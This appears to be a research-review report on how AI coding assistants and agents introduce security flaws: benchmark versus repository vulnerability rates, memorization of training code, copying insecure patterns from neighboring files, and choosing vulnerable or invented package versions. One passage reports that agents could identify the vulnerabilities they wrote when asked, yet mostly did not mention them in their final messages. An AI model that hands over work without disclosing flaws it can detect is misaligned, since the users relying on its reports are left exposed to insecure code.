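### Why these rates are so far below benchmark rates

In Veracode's July 2026 test, 44% of outputs were vulnerable. The rates in repositories are much lower, mainly because most programming work, such as renaming a button or correcting a calculation, offers little opportunity for a security flaw. Benchmark designers choose tasks where security mistakes are likely.

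If 4% of commits involved code where a mistake could cause a vulnerability, and an assistant made that mistake in 45% of them, 1.8% of all commits would be vulnerable, close to what Liu and colleagues found. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how a model can fail nearly half of a security benchmark and still produce most commits without vulnerabilities.

Developers also discard or repair some bad code before they commit it, but it is hard to tell how much this reduces vulnerabilities in repositories. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a study of ChatGPT conversations that developers shared, which found only 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C#. Those snippets came directly from the model, so the low rate can't be due to corrections before a commit. It may be low because everyday requests rarely involve security, although developers may also have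 chosen to share their better conversations.

Scanners also miss many vulnerabilities. Farhad and Dass cite a test in which six standard analysis tools together detected only 7.6% of the vulnerabilities that researchers had formally proved to exist in AI-written programs. The OpenClaw flaw is easy for a general-purpose scanner to overlook because comparing a name with a list is normal code, and the scanner has no information that senders can change their display names. Benchmarks that attack the running program can catch such flaws if someone has written the right exploit.

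False alarms, however, raise the repository rates. One rule about building file paths produced over a third of the security issues in the Liu study, but the code it flags is dangerous only if an outsider controls part of the path. The repository studies also cover only code that someone marked as AI-written, and most are limited to popular projects. Their rates help show which flaws reach repositories, but a company can't use them to determine how much of its own AI-written code is vulnerable.

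### Worse than what?

None of these studies provides a rate for human-written functions in the same projects, so they don't show whether the 7.2% rate for AI-written functions is better or worse. Liu and colleagues left out the human rate because commits without an AI signature may contain AI-written code.

A little algebra shows the size of this problem. Let *a* be the flaw rate of AI-assisted commits, *h* the rate of human-only commits, and *s* the share of unmarked commits that secretly involve AI. If marked and unmarked AI work are equally flawed, the difference between marked and unmarked commits will be

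$$a - \left[(1-s)h + sa\right] = (1-s)(a-h)$$

If half of the unmarked commits involve AI, the measured difference between marked and unmarked commits is only half the real difference between commits made with and without AI, though it still has the right sign. This assumes that marked and unmarked AI commits are otherwise alike, but they probably differ, since some tools mark their commits and others don't.

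Using code from before about 2021 would solve the contamination problem, but frameworks, scanners' rules and programmers' habits have changed since then. Within current code, projects that use agents heavily may also be newer or less carefully reviewed than the rest. In a raw comparison, the effects of all these differences would be mistaken for effects of the AI.

The available comparisons have limitations. Farhad and Dass mention a study by Wang and colleagues in which some kinds of weakness were more common in AI-tagged commits across 1,000 repositories. This difference in the mix of flaws doesn't by itself mean that AI-tagged commits had more flaws overall. *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, a blog post by the security company Pixee, cites a more direct figure from GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked passwords and access keys. In 2025, AI-assisted commits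 leaked them at about twice the base rate. The assistants could be the cause, or people could be using them more for new applications that connect to many outside services, each of which needs a key.

Experiments can avoid the attribution problem by controlling who gets an assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues compared people who had access to an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI code model, with people who had none. Schneier reports in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure* that those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts had fewer vulnerabilities, though they may have been more careful programmers to begin with.

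Sandoval and colleagues reached a different result at around the same time. They concluded that the assistant had only a small effect on security in a C programming exercise, although Schreiber and Tippe make the stronger claim that the study found better security with AI help. The two experiments used different tasks and languages, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

Neither result is strong evidence about current agents. The participants wrote programs themselves, with suggestions from a model that is now several generations old. Someone who hands a whole feature to an agent has to find the flaws in hundreds of lines they did not write. The finding about misplaced confidence may well still apply, since people who believe code is secure have less reason to check it, but that is a guess until someone tests it with today's tools.

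### Flaws per line, per developer and in total

"AI makes software less secure" can mean that AI-written code has more flaws per line, that a developer with an assistant produces more flaws, or that the world's software contains more flaws overall. The three are connected:

$$\text{total flaws} = \frac{\text{flaws}}{\text{line}} \times \frac{\text{lines}}{\text{developer}} \times \text{developers}$$

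A developer might write 1,000 lines of code a month by hand, including two flaws. If an agent raises that to 4,000 lines with one flaw per thousand, the flaw rate halves, but the developer ships four flaws a month instead of two. If the agent also lets someone who couldn't program before build an application, that person's flaws add to the total.

There is no reliable comparison of flaws per line between AI and human code in real projects. Even comparing two assistants is difficult. Schreiber and Tippe report one weakness per 1,739 lines of Python credited to Copilot and one per 399 lines credited to ChatGPT, which makes Copilot look more than four times as safe. But dividing their total lines by their total weaknesses gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order. They may have averaged the ratios of individual files, so a few long files with only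 one flaw each could dominate the result.

The Perry and Sandoval experiments come closest to measuring flaws per developer, but they gave participants fixed tasks, so they couldn't measure the extra code people write when writing it takes less effort. A company assessing its own risk needs to know its flaws per developer and estimate how many flaws its reviewers catch. If agents quadruple the amount of code and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers will probably give each line less attention.

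The evidence is strongest on the total number of security issues from AI-written code, because the volume of that code has grown so quickly. Liu and colleagues found that AI-signed commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed, so the number of issues from these commits is growing unless other people's commits fix them. Of the issues of all types that AI-signed commits introduced, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. Human programmers may well have a similar ratio, since new code generally adds flaws as well as features, so these findings don't show whether AI or humans write safer code.

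CVE counts are now a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities AI assistants introduce, because AI tools also find vulnerabilities. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that new CVEs were running 46% above the original forecast for the year, toward about 66,000, and cites AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting as causes. The research group Epoch AI counted around 2,500 serious CVEs from notable organizations in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Many of these flaws could be old. Georgia Tech's count would probably have risen sharply had it continued into the summer, even if assistants had stopped introducing new vulnerabilities.

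Some vulnerability database entries describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the US government's database, and one of them had the maximum severity score of 10. Tracing each CVE to an actual fix, as Georgia Tech does, should screen out most fake entries.

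Even an accurate total would not show how similar the flaws are. Hanqing Zhao points out in Georgia Tech's account that millions of developers use the same few models, so an attacker who finds a mistake in one project can search for it in thousands of others. The path traversal snippet from 2010 spread similarly as people copied it by hand. Many copies of one flaw are easier to attack than the same number of different flaws, but they are also easier to find with a single scanning rule.

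## Copied code: reproduction from training data and from the surrounding repository

Coding assistants can also spread vulnerabilities by reproducing code from the model's training data or imitating files in the repository where they are working.

### Exact, near-verbatim and functional copies

Researchers call two matching pieces of code clones and sort them into four types, depending on how much differs. The function below, from an imaginary online shop, calculates a bill in cents:

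```python
def order_total(price, count):
    # two items free from a dozen up
    total = price * count
    if count >= 12:
        total = total - 2 * price
    return total + 350
```

The code gives away two items with every order of twelve or more and adds 350 cents for shipping. It never checks that the count is positive, so an order of −5 items at 1,000 cents each produces a bill of −4,650 cents. A payment system that doesn't reject negative bills might pay the customer 4,650 cents.

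| Clone type | What differs from the original | Example | The flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Spacing and comments | The comment is missing | Remains |
| Type 2 | Names as well | `price` and `count` become `p` and `n` | Remains |
| Type 3 | Some statements as well | A new first line rejects counts below 1 | Gone |
| Type 4 | The whole text, but not the behavior | The version below | Remains |

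```python
def order_total(price, count):
    paid_items = count - 2 if count >= 12 else count
    return 350 + paid_items * price
```

An exact copy keeps even the spacing and comments. Near-verbatim reproduction corresponds roughly to Types 1 to 3 when the edits are small, and functional reproduction to Type 4. The match is rough because copy-detection programs usually score how much text overlaps, without identifying the kind of edit. If a model renames every variable in a short function, the overlap may be so low that only a test of the function's behavior would reveal the copy.

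In this example, the version with one added line no longer has the flaw, but the complete rewrite still does. How closely code matches the original is therefore a poor guide to whether it has the same vulnerability.

### Memory or a good guess

A model can also produce the same text as an existing file without having memorized it. Much code is boilerplate, standard text that many programs share, and two programmers working independently will often write a simple function identically.

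Raw counts of copied passages are hard to interpret. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), Yang, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 unprompted outputs from CodeParrot, a small model trained on public Python files. They searched the training data for identical passages of at least six lines and found 40,125 different ones. About 57% of the outputs contained at least one. But of 381 randomly sampled passages that they sorted by hand, 216 contained license or copyright notices and 129 contained import statements, which load packages.

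Other passages were real program logic. One inserted a user ID straight into a database query, which is the SQL injection weakness again. Program logic became more common when the researchers prompted CodeParrot with the opening line of a function, which is closer to how people use an assistant. In a sample of the same size, the number of passages with error handling rose from 9 to 32.

Yang and colleagues found that copying is more likely when the model is larger and when the passage is repeated in the training data. A version of CodeParrot with about a fourteenth as many weights produced fewer copied passages in the same test (23,574). Passages that occurred more often in the training data also occurred more often in the output (a rank correlation of 0.80). CodeParrot is a poor guide to current assistants, because it solved only 3.8% of the problems at the first attempt on a standard test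 of short Python functions.

In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) checked how often a model matches code it has never seen, to separate memory from guessing. They took 10,000 Python functions from the training data of a model called WizardCoder and 10,000 that were not in it. They gave the model everything above each function's body, including the description, and had it write the rest. Its versions of the unseen functions were generally less similar to the originals than its versions of the training functions, but a few matched perfectly, so similar text alone can't prove copying.

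The researchers then looked for a standard that no unseen function would meet. They settled on four conditions:

- The original function body has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, is above 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- At least one comment is identical.

Of the 10,000 functions from the training data, 24 met this standard, compared with none of the 10,000 unseen functions. In a second round with new functions and an additional model, 33 outputs met it, all of them from training data. A panel of five developers and three software lawyers compared these outputs with the originals, and on average each panelist ruled out independent creation for 32 of the 33.

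The standard is reliable when it finds a copy, but it misses many copies. It would miss a function that a model reproduced perfectly but with rewritten comments. It also misses short functions, although a vulnerability can fit in one line.

Xu and colleagues built the LiCoEval benchmark on this standard, using 4,187 functions from widely reused files that state their license. They tested 14 models, and even the best-performing ones produced strikingly similar code for 0.88% to 2.01% of the functions. The rates are probably lower for ordinary code, which appears less often in training data than these popular files do.

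Whenever a model produced a match, the researchers asked it for the code's license. Most models could not answer accurately, especially for copyleft licenses, which require people who distribute modified versions to pass on the same freedoms. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had some success with these. Missing license information is mainly a legal problem, and programmers have sued over it in Doe v. GitHub. But the models' inaccurate answers also suggest that asking an assistant is an unreliable way to learn where its code came from.

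### A test with two models

The counterfactual test separates memorization from guessing more directly. It gives the same prompt to a target model trained on a certain function and a reference model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on that function. If only the target reproduces the function, the target probably memorized it. If both do, the function may be boilerplate, or the reference model's training data may have contained another copy.

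*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, Meta and Imperial College London, June 2026) applied this test to the text of code and to its behavior. Training a second large model without one function would cost far too much, so the researchers used models whose developers had published earlier versions. They used the earlier version as the reference and the version after further training as the target. They tested OLMo-3 in two sizes (32 and 7 billion weights), StarCoder (15 billion) and CrystalCoder (7 billion).

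They chose functions of 10 to 50 lines from the data used in the further training. They then used a language model to keep only those with meaningful logic that an owner might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. The shop function with its two free items would qualify, unlike a function that only opens a file. This produced 5,000 functions for most datasets.

Each model received the first line of a function and up to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the code that preceded it in the original file, but not the function's written description. The researchers scored the text of each answer with BLEU, which measures overlap in runs of one to four tokens, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as near-verbatim.

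To compare behavior, they ran the original and the answer on the same inputs:

$$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x,x^{*})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{Exec}(x,I_k)=\text{Exec}(x^{*},I_k)\right]$$

*x* is the original function, *x*\* is the model's version and *I*ₖ is one of *N* test inputs. "Exec" is everything observable when the function runs, including the value it returns, any errors, its calls to other code and its changes to files. The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 if the two runs are identical and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of inputs on which both versions behave identically.

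Functions from real projects rarely run on their own, because they depend on other files and outside services. The researchers had Claude Code build a stand-in environment for each function and devise ten inputs, which took two to five minutes per function and gave a usable result for about 90% of them. A function counted as functionally memorized if it passed three tests:

1. The target's version matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
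2. The reference model's version did not.
3. The text overlap of the target's version stayed below the near-verbatim threshold.

In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The larger OLMo-3 model wrote a completely restructured function, with a BLEU score of only 0.26, that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's version matched on none, as expected, since such values can't be guessed from the function's name.

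The target models had memorized 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions near-verbatim and another 0.3% to 3.4% functionally, depending on the model and language. The larger OLMo-3 model had the highest functional rates, from 1.0% to 3.4%, with the highest in Rust and C. The smaller OLMo-3 model's functional rates were 0.7% to 2.8%, and the two older models' were 0.3% to 0.5%.

On one set of Python functions, the larger OLMo-3 model produced near-verbatim matches for 1.6% of the functions, and its reference model did so for 1.2%. Only 0.5% passed the counterfactual test. Without the reference model, the estimate would have been about three times as high.

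The text comparison and the behavior comparison found mostly different functions. For the larger OLMo-3 model, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavior test flagged, so tools that search for copied text would probably miss most such functions. Of the functions with matching text, 66.9% didn't behave like the original, often because the match was boilerplate or covered only part of the function.

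### What these rates measure

The 3.4% rate is the share of selected training functions that a model reproduced when given the original lead-in, not the share of an assistant's output that is copied. Developers' requests rarely begin with the exact text of a training file, although an agent editing a well-known open-source project may well have such text in its context. The filter for meaningful logic also excludes most simple code, and the study didn't test the models behind commercial assistants.

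Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the target model may have produced some of the functional matches because it was better at programming, not because it had memorized the code, since it had more training than its reference model. Cases like the city values are hard to explain that way, but the paper doesn't report what share of the matches are that distinctive.

The result about duplicates may matter most for tracing code to its origin. Python functions with a functional match had on average 83 variants in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions without any match. Exact repetition mattered much less for functional copies. The model had probably learned the logic from many variants at once, and if so, a developer could not name a single file as the source.

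The study also did not look for vulnerabilities, and its behavior score is not designed to detect them. Suppose one of the ten inputs for the shop function is a negative count. A rewritten version that rejects negative counts would still match on the other nine and score 0.9, so it would be classed as a functional copy even though it no longer had the flaw. Vulnerabilities tend to show up on unusual inputs, and an 80% threshold allows two versions to differ on those inputs.

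### Code with a known vulnerability

A more direct approach is to start with code with a known CVE and see whether an assistant writes the flaw again. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, did this for 153 flaws in C and C++ projects. They took the vulnerable version of each file, deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, and let Copilot continue.

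Copilot's first suggestion contained the original flaw in 51 of 153 cases (33%) and the later fix in 39 (25%). In the remaining 63 cases it matched neither, and the researchers did not check whether those suggestions were secure. Of the 51 suggestions that contained the original flaw, 35 were identical to the original code, and programmers judged the other 16 to be close enough to count as matches.

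Some of the identical suggestions have a simpler explanation than memorization. In one case, the original programmer had forgotten a check, and Copilot suggested the line that came next in the original code. The study counted this as repeating the vulnerability, but any tool that predicts a likely next line could do the same without having seen the file. The fixes had also been public since 2019 or earlier, before Copilot existed. If Copilot had mainly been reproducing current versions of these projects, it should have produced the fix far more often than the flaw. But old versions survive in copies of a project, and nobody outside the company knew which versions Copilot had been trained on. Asare and colleagues concluded that they had no definitive evidence of memorization.

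The evidence of copying is better for the path traversal snippet. Chatbots produced code with the same flaw even when Akhoundali and colleagues explicitly asked for secure code. The snippet was common on GitHub, so this fits the finding that models reproduce what appears many times in their training data. The evidence is still indirect, because no one had a comparable model trained without the snippet.

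None of these studies ran the counterfactual test on code with a known CVE, so it remains unknown how often models reproduce a particular vulnerable function from training data and how often they generate the same flaw independently.

### Copying from neighboring files

Researchers can isolate copying from the repository more easily than copying from training data, because they can change the repository without changing the model. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents the same task twice and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

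For their more realistic experiment, the researchers used 20 places in five open-source C and C++ projects where programmers had once written a memory error. They blanked out the code at each place and described what it should do, without mentioning security. Then they prepared two versions of the repository, one where similar code elsewhere contained the safety check the task needed and one where it didn't.

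One of the projects is OpenSC, which lets computers work with smart cards. The missing code had to add a two-byte file number to the end of a path. Another file in the project, for a different type of card, did something similar. In simplified form, the secure version of such code is:

```c
if (path->len + 2 > MAX_PATH_SIZE)
    return ERROR_TOO_LONG;
path->value[path->len++] = id >> 8;
path->value[path->len++] = id & 0xFF;
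```

Without the first two lines, the program writes past the end of the space reserved for a path when the path already fills it. GPT-5.6 Sol added a length check to the new code when the neighboring file had one and left it out otherwise. The researchers looked for such errors by rebuilding the project and feeding it an input known to crash the flawed version.

In the other experiment, agents wrote a complete web backend in a folder next to up to five finished backends that they didn't need for the task. This gave the researchers more control, because they could make the neighboring backends secure or insecure, or remove them. They combined 24 application designs with four programming languages and frameworks to make 96 tasks.

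They measured the effect with the score for code that both works and withstands attack:

$$\text{gap}=\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(R^{+})-\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(R^{-})$$

*R*⁺ is the repository with secure neighboring code, and *R*⁻ is the same repository with insecure neighboring code. In the C and C++ tasks, working code means only that the project builds.

| Tasks | Comparison | Average change, in percentage points | Range across agents |
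|---|---|---|---|
| Web backends | Insecure neighbors instead of none | −3.4 | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Web backends | Secure neighbors instead of none | +4.4 | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| Web backends | Insecure neighbors instead of secure ones | −7.8 | Largest: −12.5 |
| C and C++ projects | Insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 | −25.0 to −49.0 |

The 7.8-point and 35.4-point figures are comparable across experiments. The 3.4-point figure measures the harm relative to having no surrounding code, a baseline the C and C++ experiment lacks because the missing code can't exist apart from its project.

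Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger in the C and C++ projects because agents have to read the surrounding code to complete the task. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in language and type of flaw. The team selected the C and C++ tasks for having similar code nearby, so the 35.4-point figure applies to work where an obvious template exists.

The agents seem to copy specific insecure patterns rather than become careless in general. When the neighboring backends had only weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new application, the results barely changed. When the agents were told to follow the existing style, five insecure neighboring backends did more harm than one.

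This experiment also helps separate the repository's influence from that of training. All the C and C++ projects are public, so the models may have been trained on them, including the original flaw and its fix. But each model's training was the same for both versions of the repository. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts with secure neighboring code and 42% with insecure code. Memorized code and general habits can explain at most the 9% of attempts that failed in the secure version, so most of the 58% that failed in the insecure version did so because of the neighboring code.

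### Instructions and self-review

Developers often ask an agent to match a project's style, which makes the copying stronger. With such an instruction, the gap in the C and C++ tasks grew from 25 to 49 points to between 39 and 55. In the backend tasks, insecure neighboring code hurt GLM 5.3's results by 9 points, up from 4.5, and secure neighboring code also helped more.

Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap between results with secure and insecure neighboring code, as did a general reminder to follow security best practices, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained in the C and C++ tasks. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the neighboring code was secure, but in only 68% when it wasn't. In the backend tasks, the warning about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code. Agents apparently relied less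 on all existing code instead of separating good examples from bad ones.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the remaining failures. The researchers asked three agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers instead asked why the agents had written the code that way, 76.5% of the explanations cited another place in the project with a similar flaw.

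The explanations are weak evidence by themselves, because a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact. They are more believable here because the experiment had already shown that changing the neighboring code changes the result. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the 69.9% figure doesn't show how often the agents would report a bug in code that has none.

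The agents rarely warned users about vulnerabilities without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the vulnerability in its final message in 11.8% of the vulnerable cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. Because the agents could find these flaws when asked, a separate review step before they hand over their work could catch many of them, though the researchers did not test whether the agents would repair them correctly.

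### An earlier study that found no effect

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review published eleven months before the ETH study, came to the opposite conclusion, that models don't pick up vulnerabilities from single examples. The researchers took 200 short C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, showed six models either the vulnerable or the patched version of each, and asked them to write similar code. About 45% of the results were vulnerable to begin with. Seeing a vulnerable example raised the rate by 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant, and seeing a patched example didn't lower it.

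The study was too small to support such a firm conclusion. With 200 functions in each group and a rate near 45%, chance alone typically produces a difference of about five percentage points (one standard error). The study would usually have missed an effect the size of ETH's backend results, 3.4 or even 7.8 points.

The detailed results also suggest an effect. On average, each model produced 47.8 vulnerabilities only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 only after the patched one. The difference is 16.6 functions, or 8.3% of 200, though Wu and colleagues describe the results as symmetric. That is more than the 5.5% they give as the maximum, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

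However, chance could not have hidden an effect of 35 points, so the contrast with the C and C++ tasks must come from the design of the studies. ETH's agents explored a real project and had to make their code fit into it. They could also see the same pattern several times, and the same flaw was always possible in the missing code. The models in the 2025 study saw a single function outside its project. They were also older (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were among them), and the researchers appear to have used a language model to detect vulnerabilities, which is less reliable than finding an input that crashes the program.

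The studies suggest that one bad example in a prompt does little harm, but that insecure code does a great deal of harm when an agent has to build on it. They disagree less about patched examples than they seem to. Secure neighboring code improved GLM 5.3's backends by only 1.4 points, and it added little or nothing for any agent once the prompt included a security reminder.

### Which kind of copying matters more for security

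On this evidence, copying from the repository is the greater security problem. The ETH team used working exploits to show that this copying causes current agents to write more vulnerabilities in response to ordinary requests. The best study of copying from training data found rates of a few percent at most under favorable conditions, and only some of the copied functions would have been vulnerable.

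The percentages can't be compared directly, since one is a loss of security in selected tasks and the other is a share of training functions, but a rough calculation makes the comparison fairer. The ETH team started with 804 suitable flaws, found similar-looking code elsewhere in the project for 253 of them, and kept 20 of the roughly 50 they reviewed by hand. This suggests that the experiment would apply to about one flaw in eight. If neighboring code had no influence on the rest, the average loss across all 804 would be four or five points instead of 35. That is still a substantial effect, and some of the rejected cases probably had usable templates too.

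The comparison covers only the copying of recognizable code. Models also learn insecure coding patterns from training data, and these probably cause more vulnerabilities than either kind of copying. In ETH's backend tasks, for instance, a security reminder substantially improved the results even with no neighboring code to imitate.

Vulnerabilities copied within a repository are easier to find than those reproduced from training data, because the original is still in the developer's own project rather than someone else's. A developer who learns of one flaw can search the project for others like it, and can fix old code before giving an agent a related task so that the agent doesn't copy its flaws.

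## Outdated code: old library versions, retired functions and packages that do not exist

Training data causes problems besides copying because it is out of date by the time anyone uses the model. An assistant that relies on it can choose a package release with known vulnerabilities, call a function that the maintainers have retired, or name a package that doesn't exist. All three look like normal code, but they behave differently when someone runs the code.

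| Fault | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | `cryptography==41.0.3` | It installs and works |
| Retired function | `scipy.histogram`, which `numpy.histogram` replaces | A warning, or an error once the maintainers have removed the function |
| Invented package | A plausible name that nobody has registered | Installation fails, unless someone has since registered the name |

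### Why models fall behind

A model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff and covers older releases better than recent ones, because a release from three years before the cutoff has had time to appear in tutorials, forum answers and manifests, while one from the final month has hardly appeared anywhere. Developers also tend to leave old code in place. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22% of their calls to deprecated functions, which maintainers advise against using and may later remove.

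Wang and colleagues, who reported the `cryptography` example, measured this lag in ten models. Depending on the model, the median release chosen was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. Both extremes are uncertain because the researchers learned those two models' cutoffs, and four others, by asking the models. GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, lagged by about 16 months.

Invented packages have a partly different cause, since a model can produce a package name that no old page mentioned. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a request to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for Python packages that work with a weather center's tools. The model listed real packages alongside made-up ones with equally plausible names. It had learned what package names look like but could not reliably distinguish real ones from invented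 ones.

### Vulnerable versions in PinTrace

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called PinTrace from 1,000 programming questions that people had asked on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. The questions involve 267 Python libraries, each with a known vulnerability in at least one release. The ten models answered every question in two formats. In one, they had to put the version in a comment next to each import:

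```python
from cryptography.fernet import Fernet  # version==41.0.3
```

In the other, the models wrote a separate manifest, which could contain `cryptography==41.0.3` or just `cryptography`. GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95% of library uses in comments but only 6% in manifests. Across all ten models, the share ranged from 27% to 95% in comments and from 6% to 59% in manifests.

When library versions appeared in comments, 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks involved at least one release with a known CVE, depending on the model. Of the vulnerable releases, 63% to 75% had a high or critical severity rating.

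The paper describes these as rates among tasks where the model specified a version, but its formula divides by all 1,000 tasks. When a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026, which could have a known CVE. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 36.70%, but it gave versions for only 27% of library uses, so the rate is weak evidence about the versions it chooses.

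GPT-5.4's rate of 46.2% is more informative because the model chose nearly all the versions itself. When it left most versions out of the manifests it wrote, 28.1% of tasks still involved a vulnerable release. The difference of 18 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the model's version choices added to the rate.

The models also tended to choose the same releases. Version 2.31.0 made up 75% of the versions they gave for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages that has more than 50 releases. At least nine of the ten models chose this version, which has known vulnerabilities. Developers who switch models may therefore get the same vulnerable version.

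The most common vulnerable release in the study, Django 6.0.1, is probably an artifact of the researchers' rule of filling in the newest release. Django's developers published it in January 2026. The researchers counted it for all ten models, but they also found that GPT-5.4 never wrote a version newer than its August 2025 cutoff.

Between 72% and 91% of the CVEs were public before the model's training cutoff. The researchers conclude that the exposure was avoidable in principle, but a model may have been trained on an advisory and still not connect it with the version number it is writing. The advisory might appear on a few pages, while the version number might appear in thousands of manifests.

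A release with a known CVE doesn't necessarily make a program vulnerable. For example, CVE-2023-49083 in `cryptography` 41.0.3 can crash a program only if it loads certificates in the PKCS7 format. The developer still has to check whether each of the release's seven CVEs affects the program, or move to a newer release. Moving can be difficult because, for 95% of the vulnerable releases the models chose, every release with the same major version (the first number) also had a known CVE. A new major version may have changed or removed functions that the program uses.

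Many of the old releases also failed to install. The test used Python 3.12, which no longer includes the `distutils` module that some of them need. The range falls to 8–26% of tasks if a task counts only when its packages installed, the code passed an automated check against them, and at least one release was vulnerable. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate because its code worked most often.

Models also invented versions of real packages. About 11% of the versions in comments didn't exist. One example is `opencv-python` 4.8.0, since the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. Inventing a version is less dangerous than inventing a package, because only a package's owners can publish new versions of it.

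### Telling the model to be careful, or telling it the version

Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce the exposure. In one test, they told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs. In another, they looked up a suitable version of each library in a vulnerability database and included it in the prompt. The table shows five of the ten models, including those with the highest and lowest original rates.

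| Share of tasks with a vulnerable release | Original prompt | Told to avoid known CVEs | Given versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |

The instruction lowered the rate by at most 2.2 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it. Supplying versions helped every model. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate from 7% to 46% on a separate benchmark that tests whether the code works. Adding descriptions of each library's functions made little further difference.

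The researchers used the same database to choose the versions and to grade the results, so the test mainly shows that models use the versions they are given. Some vulnerabilities remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without a known CVE, and because models added libraries that weren't on the list. *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar result from CleanStart, a software security vendor: live registry data cut high- and critical-risk recommendations by roughly 70%. CleanStart compiled its report partly from published research, so the result may not be independent evidence.

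### Version choices in real pull requests

The rates are much lower in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from agents and people. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version already known to be vulnerable 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available in 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable one.

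PinTrace's rates are higher partly because it includes only libraries with a history of vulnerabilities and counts whole tasks, which often involve several libraries. It also counts CVEs that became public after a release was already in use, while Singla and colleagues counted only those known when someone opened the pull request.

The vulnerable versions that agents chose were also harder to fix. Moving to a patched release required a major version upgrade in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for people. Overall, agents' pull requests introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people's pull requests fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

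These totals don't show that people would have done better on the same work. The human pull requests contained about ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two, which suggests that the human sample included more large maintenance updates. Singla and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks.

### Retired functions

Maintainers sometimes retire functions for security reasons. Python's `ssl.wrap_socket`, for example, opened an encrypted connection without checking that the server was the one the program meant to reach. Python's developers deprecated it in 2018 and removed it in 2023. If an assistant writes code that calls it, the code is insecure on old versions of Python and raises an error on new ones. A developer can also end up with a vulnerable version by responding to the error with an older release that still has the function.

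*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues, a different group from the PinTrace team, tested models on eight Python libraries and found that 25% to 38% of their calls were to deprecated functions. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) puts the figure for GPT-3.5 at 37.4%. The tests focused on places where either a deprecated function or its replacement would fit, so these figures aren't shares of all function calls.

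Ashik and colleagues tested whether telling a model about a library change stops it from writing outdated code. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 (45 retired functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones) and gave 11 models a short description of each. The models tried to follow the description in 75% of cases, but only 43% of those attempts ran. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about a third of all answers ran. With the full documentation, 66% of the attempts ran, and having models reason through the change or check their own code added about 11 points.

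The use of old functions explains only some of the failures. When models didn't follow the description, they used the old function in 16% of cases and left out the required function altogether in 42%. Many attempts that followed the description but didn't run had wrong parameters. Models may have trouble using unfamiliar functions even when they don't fall back on the old ones.

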